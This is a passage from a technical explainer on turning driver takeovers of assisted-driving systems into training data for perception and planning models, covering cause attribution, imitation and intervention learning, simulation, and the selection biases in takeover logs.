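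The method first trains a network on the planner's past driving to predict where each nearby road user could be one second later. For every moment before a disengagement, it generates 1,000 possible positions for each road user and fits a probability distribution to them. If the road user's actual position had a probability below 0.01%, the method labels the behaviour out of distribution, meaning unlike the planner's past experience. It takes the period from the first such moment until the driver takes over as the cause of the disengagement. If every road user behaved as expected, the method classes the disengagement as casual and discards it.

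In one example, a pedestrian who seemed likely to give way sped up instead, and the method placed the start of the cause at that moment. Finding the right moment made a large difference in the simulator. After retraining, the planner passed 82% and 81% of the test cases in two scenarios, compared with 49% and 50% when the researchers chose the starting moment at random. (Training on corrections that come too late is a problem of its own.)

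The method's reported success with casual disengagements is less convincing. It correctly found no cause in 92.5% of 2,400 cases, but these were frames of normal driving that the researchers assumed to be casual disengagements. The test therefore shows that the method seldom finds a cause when nothing happens, but not how well it recognises a real casual takeover, in which a nervous driver may be reacting to the kind of odd behaviour the method looks for. The rate rose to 99.7% when the researchers considered only road users within 20 metres. That limit may suit a city street but may be too short for a motorway, where a car at 110 km/h covers 20 metres in about two-thirds of a second.

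A team that wants to improve perception faces a more serious problem, because the method tends to discard clips of objects that the perception system missed. Zhou and colleagues also tested it on missed litter in the road, and it found no planner-related cause in 568 of 600 frames. They counted this as a success, since retraining the planner would not fix the perception. The method would very probably discard the clip of the unlit van too, because an object missing from the car's list cannot behave unexpectedly. Anyone using this method should keep the discarded clips and search them separately for missed objects.

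### Tesla's takeover-reason menu

Tesla tried to collect reasons from its customers at a much larger scale. Its cars already showed a prompt after a takeover from FSD, but drivers could ignore it, and it disappeared after a few seconds. Tesla began requiring an answer in late April 2026, with FSD version 14.3.2, according to Electrek's *Tesla now forces drivers to give feedback when intervening on ‘Full Self-Driving’* (2026). The prompt stayed on the screen until the driver chose a reason or recorded a voice note.

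The first version of the menu offered "Preference", "Comfort", "Critical" and "Other". Tesla replaced "Other" with "Navigation" within days, after owners complained, according to Teslarati's *Tesla revises new Intervention Reporting system with Full Self-Driving* (2026). By 1 May, Tesla had redesigned the menu again, moving it from the centre of the screen to a less obtrusive position, according to Tesla North's *Tesla Refines FSD Intervention Screen with Slicker, Less Obtrusive Design* (2026). In the release notes for version 14.3.3, reproduced in Tessie's *Version 2026.14.6.6* (2026), Tesla asked drivers to help by "selecting an intervention reason on the main screen after taking over".

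The same notes announced a display of the driver's longest streak without an intervention. This gives drivers a small reason not to take over, so it could affect which events are logged, in addition to the menu's effect on their labels.

Some takeovers fit none of the options. The Teslarati writer sometimes took over to reverse into a parking space, which FSD did not let him request, and chose "Preference" although he had no complaint about the driving. Other drivers told Electrek they tapped an option at random to clear the screen. Double-tapping the microphone button also cleared it, by sending an empty voice note. The prompt appeared just after the takeover, when the driver most needed to watch the road.

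By late November 2026, the menu had disappeared from the early-access release of FSD version 15. Tesla has not explained the removal. Teslarati's *Tesla removed the most annoying part of Full Self-Driving* (2026) reports that many owners had been so annoyed that they pressed "Critical" every time, but it gives no count. The article lists the options as "Parking", "Navigation", "Critical" and "Other", so Tesla had apparently changed them again since May. Anyone combining these labels would need to know which menu each driver saw. The menu did not appear during phone calls, so takeovers by drivers on the phone would have no label.

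Tesla's release notes for version 15 claim a 25-fold improvement in the "critical intervention rate". *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026) points out that Tesla has not defined a critical intervention or given the baseline. If Tesla calculated the rate from the menu, annoyed owners would have inflated the figure for version 14, and version 15 would have no comparable figure. Tesla may well have used another definition, but outsiders cannot check.

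Requiring drivers to answer was probably the wrong choice. With a "skip" button, Tesla would have received fewer answers, but it could have counted the skips. Tesla cannot tell a false "Critical" from a real one without reviewing the clip. A better design might ask about a small random sample of takeovers after the car has parked, and include "no problem" among the answers.

### Takeovers that nobody decided to make

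Drivers cannot report why they took over if they did not notice doing so. The clearest examples are 111 crashes in which Tesla drivers seemed to have switched off Autosteer by accident. NHTSA studied 55 of them in detail. Some drivers had turned the wheel hard enough to pass the override threshold, and the car then drifted out of its lane. Others had steered intermittently, but enough to change the car's direction. Cruise control maintained the car's speed, and the car usually ran off the road without hitting another vehicle first. In 43 of the 55, the crash came less than five seconds after the override.

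If the log treats steering as a separate state, an override the driver hasn't noticed begins like a deliberate takeover, with the driver's hand on the wheel and the steering assistance switching off. A planner trained to copy the driver's path afterwards would learn to leave the road. Engineers can look for these cases by checking what follows the override. If cruise control stays on, the car drifts and the driver barely steers or brakes, the driver probably doesn't know that the steering assistance is off. The remedy is a clearer warning or a different override design, not more training data for perception.

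It is unclear how common accidental takeovers are. In the Porsche study, 2.3% of interventions were unintentional, but most of these drivers had noticed the mistake, since they recorded a note about it. NHTSA looked only at crashes, so its count leaves out accidental overrides that ended harmlessly.

### Choosing a method

The four usual ways of assigning a cause differ in cost and in the mistakes they make.

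| Method | Cost | Typical error |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's report | Little for the company, but it interrupts the driver | A careless answer, or an honest one from a driver who doesn't know what failed |
| Rules | Very little per clip, after engineers have written and tested them on each car model | A reaction to danger counted as a planned manoeuvre |
| Human review | High, because people must watch every clip | A guess at the driver's intention, made from the video |
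| Vision-language model | Computing time for several runs per clip | A visible hazard that had nothing to do with the takeover |

Human review is practical for a research dataset. ADAS-TO contains 87 hours of video, so four experts could each watch all of it once in about 350 working hours in total. A company whose fleet records millions of takeovers would need a faster method for most clips. It makes sense to run the rules on every clip and use a vision-language model on clips whose cause the rules can't identify. People can then review a random sample from every category, including the clips marked for deletion. The company should record each clip's probability of being sampled, because it will need those probabilities to reweight the results.

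Reviewers also need an "unknown" label, and they should use it freely. Schwager and colleagues could not establish the reason for some interventions even with a week of voice notes from coworkers who knew the system well. The database should have separate fields for the driver's reason and the system's error. For the unlit van, the first field might read "braked for obstacle" and the second "vehicle missing from object list". A perception engineer could then find the clip by searching the second field alone.

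## Turning takeovers into training signals

Once a takeover clip has been correctly sorted, it still needs a target output before it can be used for training. A network learns from inputs paired with target outputs, and the clip contains the input but no obvious target. Engineers can create one in four ways. They can use later frames to work out what was on the road and turn that into a label for perception. They can use the driver's actions as the target for the model to copy. They can label the system's driving just before the takeover as bad. Or they can rebuild the scene in a simulator and train the model by having it drive there. Each approach relies on the driver for something different, so a clip that is useful for one can be harmful for another.

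### Labelling with hindsight

In hindsight labelling, engineers use the takeover only to find the relevant moment, and they get the label from the rest of the clip. The perception network in the earlier example misses the unlit van at 150 metres because the van looks small and dark. A few seconds later, the car has stopped behind the van, which fills much of the image. A labeller, or a large offline network with access to the whole clip, draws a box around the van in these late frames and carries the box back to the earlier ones.

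For a stationary object, this only takes geometry. Let T_t be the transformation from the car's coordinates at time t to fixed map coordinates. If the van is at position x_s relative to the car at a later time s, its position relative to the car at time t was

x_t = T_t⁻¹ T_s x_s.

An error of half a degree in the car's estimated heading shifts the van's estimated position 1.3 metres sideways at 150 metres, which is more than a third of a typical lane's width. A moving vehicle is harder to label because it was somewhere else in the earlier frames, so the labeller has to track it backwards.

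The label also has to match what the sensors could detect at the time. In the example, the car ahead hid the van until it changed lanes. The formula would put a box in the earlier frames too, which would train the network to report vans it can't see. Distance causes a similar problem. With a camera that has 16 pixels per degree, a van two metres wide covers about 61 pixels at 30 metres but only 12 at 150. If those 12 pixels look the same as a patch of dark road, training on the label makes the network guess. Engineers should record whether the object was visible in each frame and leave out the frames where it wasn't.

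The main advantage of hindsight labelling is that it is still useful when a takeover was unnecessary or late. If a nervous driver brakes on an empty road, the labeller finds no missing object and the company loses only some labelling time. How late the driver reacted hardly matters either. The sensors must have recorded the object clearly at some point, which may not happen if the driver turns off the road early. The method doesn't require a takeover, so engineers can use it on clips from any trigger.

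### Copying the driver

The simplest way to train a planner is behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to reproduce what a person did in each recorded situation. But a small error can put the car somewhere a good driver would never be. The network has no example to follow there, so it makes a larger error. In the worst case, the total error grows with the square of the drive's length.

In *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010) proposed a remedy called DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation". The network drives, an expert gives the correct action for each situation the network gets into, and the network trains again on the old and new examples together. Repeating this cycle reduces the growth in error from quadratic to linear. They tested it on steering in a racing game, among other tasks.

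DAgger is awkward in a real car because the expert has to say how to steer without feeling the car respond. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) instead lets the human decide when to take control (HG stands for "human-gated"). A person watches the network drive, takes over when the situation becomes unsafe, brings the car back to safety and then returns control. Only recordings of the person's own driving are added to the training set. Drivers take over from driver-assistance systems in much the same way, so their takeovers look like ready-made training data.

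In the experiment, a car had to weave between stationary cars placed about 30 metres apart on a two-lane road. Each method started with a network trained on 10,000 examples and added about 2,000 more in each of five rounds. In simulation, HG-DAgger learned faster than DAgger or behavioural cloning, as measured by collisions and road departures per metre. The team also used a real car with simulated obstacles. In both settings, the network received measurements such as the distance to each lane edge and to the nearest obstacle in each lane, so the experiment did not test perception.

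According to a footnote, HG-DAgger is unsuitable where the human cannot quickly identify and react to unsafe situations. A customer who has been supervising a good motorway driver-assistance system for an hour arguably cannot do so.

Kelly and colleagues also point out that the human has information the network lacks. This is a serious problem when perception has failed. If the van is missing from the planner's input, the clip shows the driver braking hard on an apparently empty road at dusk, while thousands of other clips show drivers holding a steady speed with much the same input. The planner cannot fit both, and it may learn to brake occasionally for no reason. Copying the driver is therefore safe only if the planner's input contains the reason for the driver's action.

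### Treating the takeover as a verdict

A driver can often tell that the car is doing something wrong without showing the best response. Spencer, Choudhury and colleagues (2021), in *Expert Intervention Learning*, use the timing of a takeover as well as the driver's actions. They train a function Q(s, a) that gives a cost to each action a in each situation s, and the car then chooses the action with the lowest cost. The recordings impose three conditions, where B is a fixed threshold:

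- Q(s, a) ≤ B while the system drives undisturbed, because the driver apparently found this good enough.
- Q(s, a) > B in the last stretch before the takeover.
- Q(s, a) < Q(s, a′) for every other action a′ while the driver is correcting, so that the car learns to copy the correction.

Training penalises each violation in proportion to its size. If the driver took over late, engineers can also label the start of the correction as a bad situation while still training the model to copy the driver's actions there. In a driving task, the method needed only about one minute of expert control to learn to avoid collisions, because it also learned from the time when the expert did not intervene.

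*RLIF* (Luo, Dong and colleagues, 2023) uses interventions as a reward signal instead of requiring the network to copy the driver. It gives a reward of −1 to the step just before each intervention and 0 to every other step, then uses reinforcement learning to find behaviour that avoids the −1. The paper gives the example of a safety driver who slams on the brakes just before a collision. A network that copied this would learn to brake at the last moment instead of learning to avoid such situations.

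Reinforcement learning values each situation by the rewards likely to follow it, so the penalty for a takeover also lowers the value of the situations that led to it. With ten steps a second and a discount of 0.99 per step, a situation that leads inevitably to a takeover three seconds later has a value of about −0.74. If similar situations often end without a takeover, the average penalty is smaller. Given enough examples, the method can therefore estimate where the trouble began.

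Luo and colleagues report that RLIF performed on average two to three times as well as the best DAgger variant on their simulated control tasks, with an even larger advantage when the expert was poor. Under RLIF, the driver does not have to act well but does have to intervene at the right moments. In one simulated set-up, the expert intervened with about 95% probability whenever the robot's action was worse than a reference by a set margin.

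Customers are much less consistent. More than half of the interventions in the Porsche study came from personal preference, and RLIF would penalise the system for each of them unless engineers removed them first. A driver who always takes over to leave the motorway at the exit for home would teach the car that approaching this exit is a mistake. Both methods also count driving without a takeover as acceptable, although the driver may not have noticed an error.

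Most carmakers also cannot repeat the learning cycle quickly, because they must test each new version before it reaches customers. According to *Post-Training in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (2026), a survey of methods for improving a model after its initial training, engineers still mostly use feedback signals offline, in a single round of training on a fixed dataset.

### Rebuilding the scene

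The last approach, which DRARL follows, uses the takeover to choose a scene to simulate. The model can then try many responses in the simulator and learn from the outcomes, so the driver's response does not have to be good.

The main choice is what to rebuild. An object-level simulator represents other road users as moving boxes. It takes little compute to run, but if the boxes come from the car's own object list, the unlit van will be missing from the simulation and the planner can drive through its position without penalty. Engineers would first have to add the van by hindsight labelling.

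A sensor-level simulator generates new camera images or lidar data from the recorded ones, so the van remains in the images even if the network missed it. One technique, Gaussian splatting, represents the scene as many soft-edged coloured blobs, which a program can render from a slightly different position. Ren and colleagues cite two projects. RAD trains end-to-end models in scenes rebuilt in this way, and World Engine generates dangerous interactions from fleet logs and reports improvements in road tests.

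Both kinds of simulator have to assume how other people would have behaved if the car had done something else, because the log doesn't contain this. Many replay the recorded traffic unchanged. That works for a broken-down van but not for a merging driver who would have reacted to the car slowing down.

### The late-reaction problem

Drivers need time to notice a hazard, decide that the system won't handle it, and act. In the van example, the van came into view at 150 metres. If the driver brakes at 80 metres, the car has already continued at full speed for about 2.3 seconds. For a planner that looks six seconds ahead, the recorded path from the moment the van appears is therefore 2.3 seconds at a steady speed followed by hard braking. If engineers use this path as the target, they train the planner to delay braking in the same way.

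The verdict approach has a similar problem. If engineers mark only the last second before the takeover as bad, they leave out more than half of the period when the car should have been braking. If they mark the last six seconds, they include 3.7 seconds when the van was hidden and the car was following another vehicle properly.

*Improving Policy Learning from Delayed Interventions* (Zhu, Meger and Dudek, 2026) shows that late interventions can significantly degrade the trained model. They note that a longer window before the intervention includes safe actions, and that some unsafe actions occur in drives without an intervention. Their method uses the timing and location of many interventions to help separate safe actions from unsafe ones.

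### Moving the correction earlier

Ren and colleagues address late reactions with a method that starts from the recorded path but evaluates many alternatives before choosing a training target. The model plans 60 positions at intervals of 0.1 seconds, so the target has to cover six seconds.

The first step moves the driver's correction earlier. Let p_t(s) be the car's recorded position s seconds after time t, measured relative to where it was at t. The path shifted by Δ seconds is

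τ_k = p_t(0.1k + Δ) − p_t(Δ), for k = 1, …, 60.

The first term gives the recorded positions from Δ seconds later, and the subtraction moves the start of the path back to the car's current position. A correction that began at t_o now begins at t_o − Δ. Ren and colleagues create five new paths, using shifts of 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2 and 2.5 seconds.

Shifting a correction earlier doesn't change its shape, which can produce strange results. To stop from 110 km/h within 80 metres, the driver of the example car has to brake at about 5.8 m/s². With a two-second shift, the car would brake just as hard but start 61 metres earlier, so it would stop 61 metres short of the van. A person reacting at that point could have stopped at the van by braking at a comfortable 3.3 m/s². Shifted steering can be worse, because the car follows the same curve in a different place. In two of the four examples that Ren and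 colleagues illustrate, a right turn at night and a sharply curved ramp, some shifted paths leave the drivable area.

A shifted path may also start at a different speed from the car's. One second before the van takeover, a shift of 2.5 seconds would start the path 1.5 seconds into the braking, by which point the car had slowed by almost 9 m/s. The method rejects any shifted path whose initial speed differs from the car's by more than 5 m/s, or whose heading differs by more than 30 degrees, and replaces it with a randomly altered version of the recorded path.

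The second step adds the model's own paths. At every moment, the model generates 32 plans, and the method makes three variants of each by randomly stretching or shrinking it lengthwise and sideways. These 128 paths, together with the recorded path and the five shifted ones, make 134 candidates. The model's own plans matter because some takeovers are unnecessary, and in those cases an original plan may be the best target available.

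Next, a second network, the scorer, learns to rate the candidates. It receives them together with the model's overhead representation of the scene. Its loss has two parts. The first rewards the scorer for preferring the candidate i* that is closest on average to the recorded path:

L_match = −λ log[exp(s_i*) / Σ_i exp(s_i)],

where s_i is the score of candidate i. The sum leaves out the recorded path itself, since choosing it would be trivial. The weight λ is 1 for ordinary driving and for the driver's behaviour after a takeover, but only 0.1 during the six seconds before a takeover, when the recorded path is suspect.

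The second part applies only to those six seconds:

L_verdict = log[1 + exp(s_rec − s̄)],

where s_rec is the score of the recorded path and s̄ is the logarithm of the average of exp(s_i) over the alternatives. This loss is 0.69 if the recorded path scores the same as the alternatives, and approaches zero as its score falls below theirs. It tells the scorer that the recorded path was probably bad but not which alternative was better. The scorer has to learn that from the first part, which mostly reflects competent driving. Ren and colleagues thus combine a verdict on the system with a demonstration by the driver.

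Finally, the method replaces the recorded path with the best-scoring candidate as the training target, but only if the moment falls within six seconds before a takeover and the candidate scores more than 0.1 higher. The planner then trains on the remaining recorded paths and the replacements. The scorer stays at the company, so the updated model needs no extra computing power in the car.

These restrictions seem to help. With them, the method replaced about 34% of the targets in the six-second window. When Ren and colleagues removed the score margin and the time limit, it replaced 78%, and the success rate in their driving test fell from 81.4% to 79.4%.

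### What the driving test found

The team trained on the 11,162 takeover segments that passed their quality checks. For the test, they used Gaussian splatting to rebuild 596 scenes from other takeover logs. The simulator moved the car according to the model's plans and generated camera images and lidar data from each new position, while other traffic followed its recorded path. A run counted as a success if it passed automated checks, including those for collisions with road users, obstacles and kerbs.

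After excluding runs with hardware faults, the team compared the models on 587 scenes. The deployed model succeeded in 70.87%, direct imitation of the recorded paths raised this to 75.30%, and the full method reached 81.60%. The published percentages imply these counts:

| Type of scene | Scenes | Deployed model | Direct imitation | Full method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Another vehicle cuts in | 245 | 213 | 208 | 227 |
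| Meeting oncoming traffic | 57 | 35 | 45 | 47 |
| Passing an obstacle with oncoming traffic | 49 | 20 | 19 | 25 |
| Junction | 189 | 128 | 140 | 146 |
| Unprotected left turn | 47 | 20 | 30 | 34 |
| All | 587 | 416 | 442 | 479 |

Direct imitation made the model slightly worse at cut-ins (by five scenes) and at passing obstacles (by one). Learning some drivers' late reactions could have caused this, but losses this small could also be chance. The gains at junctions and in left turns were larger. The full method succeeded in 37 more scenes than direct imitation and was better in every category, which is reasonably strong evidence that imperfect takeovers contain useful information that direct imitation misses.

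It is less clear which part of the method produced the improvement. The success rate was 75.3% with one shifted path, 75.9% with three, and 81.5% with all five, which added the shifts of 2 and 2.5 seconds. Perhaps many drivers were at least two seconds late. However, success fell to 78.6% when the number of random variants per plan increased from three to five. The published results don't include a range over repeated training runs, so a difference of two or three points between versions may not mean much.

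The deployed model completed 416 of the scenes without a driver, although every scene came from a log in which a driver had taken over. Most of these takeovers therefore seem not to have been needed to prevent a collision, though some of the logs may come from older software and the simulator doesn't reproduce the road exactly. Drivers may have had other good reasons for taking over.

A model could do better on the collision checks just by braking earlier and more often, and Ren and colleagues do not report how often the new model braked without cause. The replayed traffic provides some protection against this, because a car behind will not slow down and may hit a model that stops too early. In the pedestrian scene they illustrate, the new model braked at 3.8 m/s², while the old one braked at only 2.5 m/s². The new model then drove on normally, but one scene is not enough to rule out excessive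 caution elsewhere.

### Why this doesn't show that takeovers repair perception

Because Ren and colleagues retrained only the planning part of the model, both the scorer and the planner depended on frozen perception layers. If those layers represent the road with the van as an empty road, the scorer, like the planner, lacks the information to favor a path that brakes. The gains must therefore come mostly from scenes in which the perception layers already captured the necessary information but the model planned badly. Ren and colleagues leave retraining the whole model to future work.

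To test convincingly whether takeover clips improve perception, engineers could retrain the perception layers on hindsight labels from those clips, and retrain a second copy on the same number of labelled clips chosen at random. They would then count the objects each copy missed on roads chosen independently of both sets. The second copy is needed to tell whether takeover clips help more than any other new labelled data would.

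Another gap in the test is that its scenes all came from takeover logs, so they contain only situations in which a driver acted. The test doesn't measure silent failures, the errors during engaged driving that no driver corrected and no trigger caught. It also doesn't show that the new model performs as well as the old one in ordinary traffic, which makes up nearly all of its driving.

### Learning from simulated takeovers

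Some researchers avoid the noise in customers' takeovers by having a program take over instead. In *TakeAD*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2025) ran an end-to-end model in CARLA, an open-source driving simulator. A rule-based program with access to the exact state of the simulated world ran in shadow mode. It took over for two seconds whenever it predicted a collision or its steering differed from the model's by more than a set amount.

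The model first imitated these corrections, using DAgger. It then trained on preferences, which raised the probability of the program's action relative to the model's own first choice. The two stages complement each other because imitation can make the right action more likely without sufficiently suppressing the wrong one. In the first round, imitation alone raised the share of test routes completed successfully from 25.4% to 29.8%, preferences alone raised it to 33.2%, and both together raised it to 34.9%. After several rounds, the success rate was 40.8%, and the driving score, which combines progress along the route with obedience to traffic rules, had risen from 61.8 to 71.4.

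In *CoReVLA*, Fang, Cui and colleagues (2025) also trained on preferences, but collected their takeovers from people driving in a simulator. This restores some human error without putting anyone at risk, though the drivers know a crash won't hurt them.

*Learning from Mistakes* (Gao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) treats the seconds before a takeover differently. Its system, TakeVLA, uses a model that writes a short description of what to do before planning a path. In the second before a takeover, the simulated driver has not yet acted, so there are no correct actions to copy. For that second, TakeVLA trains only the model's text output, using warnings such as "Stop now to avoid a collision", and relies on the link between text and driving to make the car react sooner.

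The average time to collision with vehicles ahead was 7.53 seconds after training on takeovers with improved text labels, and 7.99 seconds after the researchers added the one second of driving before each takeover. TakeVLA is then trained in simulated reconstructions of takeover scenes. For each scene, it generates eight responses over two simulated seconds, with penalties for colliding and for straying from the simulated driver's path. Training makes the responses that score above the group's average more likely. After three rounds of the whole process, the driving score rose from 84.8 to 89.7 and the share of successful routes from 64.8% to 73.7%.

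TakeVLA drove best when takeover-related clips made up 20% of its training examples and the original training data made up the other 80%. It drove worse as the share of takeover clips grew, and worst when trained on them alone. The best share for a real fleet could be quite different, but retraining only on takeovers is clearly risky.

Both studies tested on a fixed set of 220 routes, which did not depend on where takeovers had occurred. Unlike in a test built from takeover logs, a failure that the simulated driver never corrected could still lower the score. But the takeovers are unrealistically good, because the simulated driver is always attentive, sees every object and never intervenes to save time. The gains therefore probably overstate what the same methods would achieve with customers' recordings.

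Both models were also limited by what they could perceive. TakeAD stopped improving after four rounds. Its model could detect a traffic light but did not explicitly recognise whether it was red or green, which makes it hard to learn when to stop from a driver who can see the colour. TakeVLA's time to collision hardly improved after the first round, and Gao and colleagues suspect this is because the simulated driver had information that the model's single front camera could not provide.

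## Estimating the failures that never reach the log

TakeAD and TakeVLA learned from simulated drivers that never looked away from the road. Customers do look away, and they miss some kinds of error far more often than others, so the mix of errors in a takeover log differs from the mix on the road. A short formula describes the difference, but carmakers usually lack the most important of the numbers it requires.

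### The selection formula

Let x be a kind of error, such as braking for a shadow, and let p(x) be its share of all the errors the model makes. Its share of the log is

p(x | logged) = p(logged | x) p(x) / p(logged).

The inclusion probability, p(logged | x), is the chance that an error of kind x ends up in the log. Its average over all the model's errors is p(logged). If every kind of error had the same inclusion probability, the two terms would cancel and the log would be a small but representative sample of the errors on the road. A kind of error with twice the average inclusion probability makes up twice as large a share of the log as it does of the errors on the road.

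To enter the log through a takeover, an error has to pass four steps, so its inclusion probability is a product:

p(logged | x) = p(E | x) · p(D | E, x) · p(T | D, E, x) · p(U | T, D, E, x).

E means that the assistance is on, D that the driver notices the error and acts, T that a trigger fires, and U that the car uploads the clip and the company keeps it. Each factor is the probability of one step given that the earlier steps have happened. The factor for D is therefore the chance that a driver notices while the assistance is on, which may well be lower than the same driver's chance when driving unassisted.

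In a hypothetical example, a model brakes unnecessarily 1,000 times and misses 1,000 roadside objects, all while engaged. Drivers correct 95% of the unnecessary braking but only 5% of the missed objects. Triggers capture clips of 80% of the corrections, and the company receives and keeps half of those clips.

| | Unneeded braking | Missed roadside objects |
|---|---|---|
| Errors in engaged driving | 1,000 | 1,000 |
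| Corrected by the driver | 950 | 50 |
| Saved by a trigger | 760 | 40 |
| Uploaded and kept | 380 | 20 |

The log contains 19 clips of unneeded braking for every clip of a missed object, although the model makes the two errors equally often. A fleet ten times as large would record 3,800 clips of unneeded braking and 200 of missed objects, the same ratio.

The trigger and upload rates are the same for both errors, so they shrink the log without changing this ratio. In a real fleet, the rates would probably differ between the errors. If triggers caught only 20% of the corrections to unneeded braking, because many of these are accelerator presses, the log would contain 95 such clips and the ratio would fall below 5 to 1. The log would then look more balanced only because one bias partly offset another.

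### Missing not at random

Statisticians classify missing data by what the chance of being missing depends on. If a car randomly discards half its clips, the data are "missing completely at random", and the remaining clips are a fair sample. If cars in rural areas lose more clips because of poor mobile coverage, and the company knows where each car drives, the data are "missing at random", a confusing name for a loss that depends only on recorded information. Engineers can correct for this loss by giving the surviving rural clips more weight.

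Data are missing not at random if the chance of being missing depends on the missing information itself, even after accounting for everything recorded. Takeover logs have this problem because a driver's chance of noticing the unlit van depends on how clearly it stands out from the road, and the company has no record of this for the vans that nobody noticed.

A carmaker also can't count its missing cases the way a polling company can count the people who didn't answer, because a silent failure leaves no entry in the log. With the trigger and upload rates above, the 20 clips of missed objects could come from 100 errors of which drivers corrected half, from 1,000 of which they corrected 5%, or from 10,000 of which they corrected 0.5%.

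Choosing between these possibilities requires an estimate of the correction rate from outside the log, and that estimate must be most accurate for errors that drivers rarely notice. If drivers correct 93% of unneeded braking instead of 95%, the 380 clips imply 1,022 errors instead of 1,000. If they correct 3% of missed objects instead of 5%, the 20 clips imply 1,667 errors instead of 1,000. A two-point mistake barely changes the estimate for braking but changes the one for missed objects by two-thirds, which limits how well reweighting can correct for errors that drivers rarely notice.

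### What drivers did before crashes

Crash investigations are an obvious place to look for a correction rate. In 59 of the 109 Tesla crashes for which NHTSA could determine when the hazard appeared, an attentive driver could have seen it at least five seconds before impact, which is about as long as the car in the van example has to stop. In another 42, the driver could have seen it two to five seconds before impact, and in only eight, less than two seconds before. Yet in the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, 82% of drivers braked in the last second or not at all, and 78% steered in the last second or not at all.

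One of the fatal crashes happened in Warrenton, Virginia, in July 2023. A Model Y travelling at highway speed hit the side of a lorry turning across its path. NHTSA inspected the car and the scene and concluded that an attentive driver could have seen the lorry in time to avoid it.

These figures show that drivers can fail to react to a hazard in plain view, but they don't give the correction rate, because crash files leave out the drivers who braked in time. Suppose drivers face 10,000 dangerous errors, correct 9,900 and crash in the other 100. Even if the driver braked late or not at all in 82 of those crashes, the correction rate is 99%. A takeover log, in turn, leaves out the drivers who did nothing. Combining the two sources would require counts from the same cars over the same period, and gaps in telematics make the crash count incomplete. Both sources would still miss errors that no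 driver corrected and that caused no crash.

The available figures don't support the idea that those drivers crashed because they had less time to see the hazard. Wang and colleagues used a vision-language model to search for early visual cues in the 285 critical takeovers of ADAS-TO, and found one at least five seconds before the takeover in 57% of them. In the NHTSA crashes, the hazard was visible for five seconds or more in 54%. The comparison is rough, because the first figure is measured back from the takeover and the second from the impact.

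### Attention during assisted driving

Cars already monitor their drivers, so a company might hope to estimate the correction rate from the monitoring data. However, the drivers in the crashes that NHTSA reviewed had met Tesla's monitoring criteria at the time. (Tesla issued a recall in December 2023 to strengthen these controls, and the crashes date from before it.)

*Drivers quickly learn to skirt limits set by partial automation systems* (2024), from the US Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, reports a similar problem with Volvo's Pilot Assist. Drivers using the system were much more likely to check their phones or eat than when driving unassisted, and some did so while still meeting the car's attention requirements. A driver who has learned to nudge the wheel every few seconds will look attentive in the log.

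*Behavior change associated with using partial automation among three samples of drivers* followed 29 drivers, in three groups, for four weeks. In the last two weeks, the drivers had higher odds of being visibly distracted or having both hands off the wheel when using Pilot Assist than when driving manually. The odds with Pilot Assist had risen since the first two weeks in two of the groups and were high from the start in the third.

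This is fairly good evidence that the correction rate is lower than an engineer would guess from watching people drive normally. But the sample was only 29 drivers of one system, and distraction is only a proxy for failing to correct, since a driver may notice a stopped lorry while eating or miss it while staring at the road and thinking about something else.

### Where drivers switch the system on

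Drivers also decide when to use the assistance, which affects the first factor in the chain. In *Characterizing Level 2 Automation in a Naturalistic Driving Fleet*, Perez, Terranova and colleagues (2024) studied 47 privately driven Subarus over 191,328 miles. Adaptive cruise control and lane keeping were on together in only 7% of trips and for about 15% of the distance, mostly on motorways. The assistance is therefore usually off on country lanes, so a failure there is unlikely to enter the log however attentive the driver is.

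Time of day mattered less in this fleet. About 69% of activations came in the morning or afternoon, as did 72% of trips. Perez and colleagues cite different results from other fleets. A Dutch study had so few activations at night that the researchers left night driving out of their analysis. In another study, the odds of drivers using the assistance were 1.88 times as high in clear weather as in other conditions.

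Driving with the system engaged is the right population to study if customers will keep using the system as they do now, but not if the company plans to open it to more roads or if a new sensor suite leads people to use it in the rain. A scarcity of rain failures in the old log would then reflect drivers' reluctance to use the system in the rain, and the company could easily mistake it for a strength of the model.

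The choice to engage the assistance may also be linked to attention. If people switch it on to read a message, the system is on when they are least likely to notice an error. AAA Foundation for Traffic Safety's *Prevalence of Drowsy & Distracted Driving While Using Partial Driving Automation* (2025) describes a project to test this with over 230 drivers, each observed for up to 18 months. It compares driving with the assistance on to driving with it available but off, which should separate the effect of the system from the effect of the road better than a comparison with all manual driving.

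### A few drivers supply much of the log

In ADAS-TO, ten of the 327 drivers supplied 40.4% of the clips, while the median driver supplied 15. Clips from one driver tend to show the same commute, the same car and the same habits, so they carry less information than clips from different people. A standard formula for the effective number of drivers is

N_eff = (Σ n_i)² / Σ n_i²,

where n_i is the number of clips from driver i. If everyone contributed equally, N_eff would be 327. With ten drivers supplying 40.4%, it can't be higher than about 57, and it is lower if the contributions within the two groups were also uneven. For a question about drivers' habits, such as how early they brake, the 15,659 clips are therefore worth no more than clips from 57 equal contributors.

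Wang and colleagues recommend putting all of a driver's clips in either the training set or the test set. Otherwise a model can score well by recognising a road it has already seen. It is also useful to repeat the analysis without the largest contributors. Wang and Zhou did this when studying whether drivers take over more often if the car closes on the vehicle ahead faster than a model of human braking predicts. In their main analysis, each step up in this measure raised the odds of a disengagement in the next quarter of a second by about 20%. Without the five drivers who contributed most, the number of disengagements fell from 308 to 233 and the estimate rose to 24%, so the finding didn't depend on them.

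Neither check covers people who never took part. Many contributors to ADAS-TO were volunteers from online forums and user groups, and people who fit a device to the windscreen to run open-source driving software are probably not typical car owners. A carmaker can collect data from ordinary customers, but frequent users will still dominate its log. In a survey of 386 Tesla owners cited by Perez and colleagues, the most frequent users (15% of the sample) said they used the system on 92% of their trips, and the least frequent (10%) on 25%.

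### Takeovers without exposure

A collection of takeovers also lacks the denominator needed to calculate how often takeovers occur. Wang and Zhou state that absolute takeover probabilities "require continuous driving exposure", meaning a record of all driving with the system engaged, including the hours without a takeover.

In the paper's main sample, 308 of 1,887 episodes in which the car was closing on another vehicle ended in a disengagement within three seconds. That 16% isn't the chance that a driver will take over in such an episode, because the researchers chose how many uneventful episodes to include. They sampled about 1,270 of the 5,200 that qualified. If they had included all 5,200, the share would have been about 5%, and even the full 5,200 came only from drives that contained a takeover. Comparisons between episodes are less sensitive to the number sampled, so the paper reports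 odds ratios.

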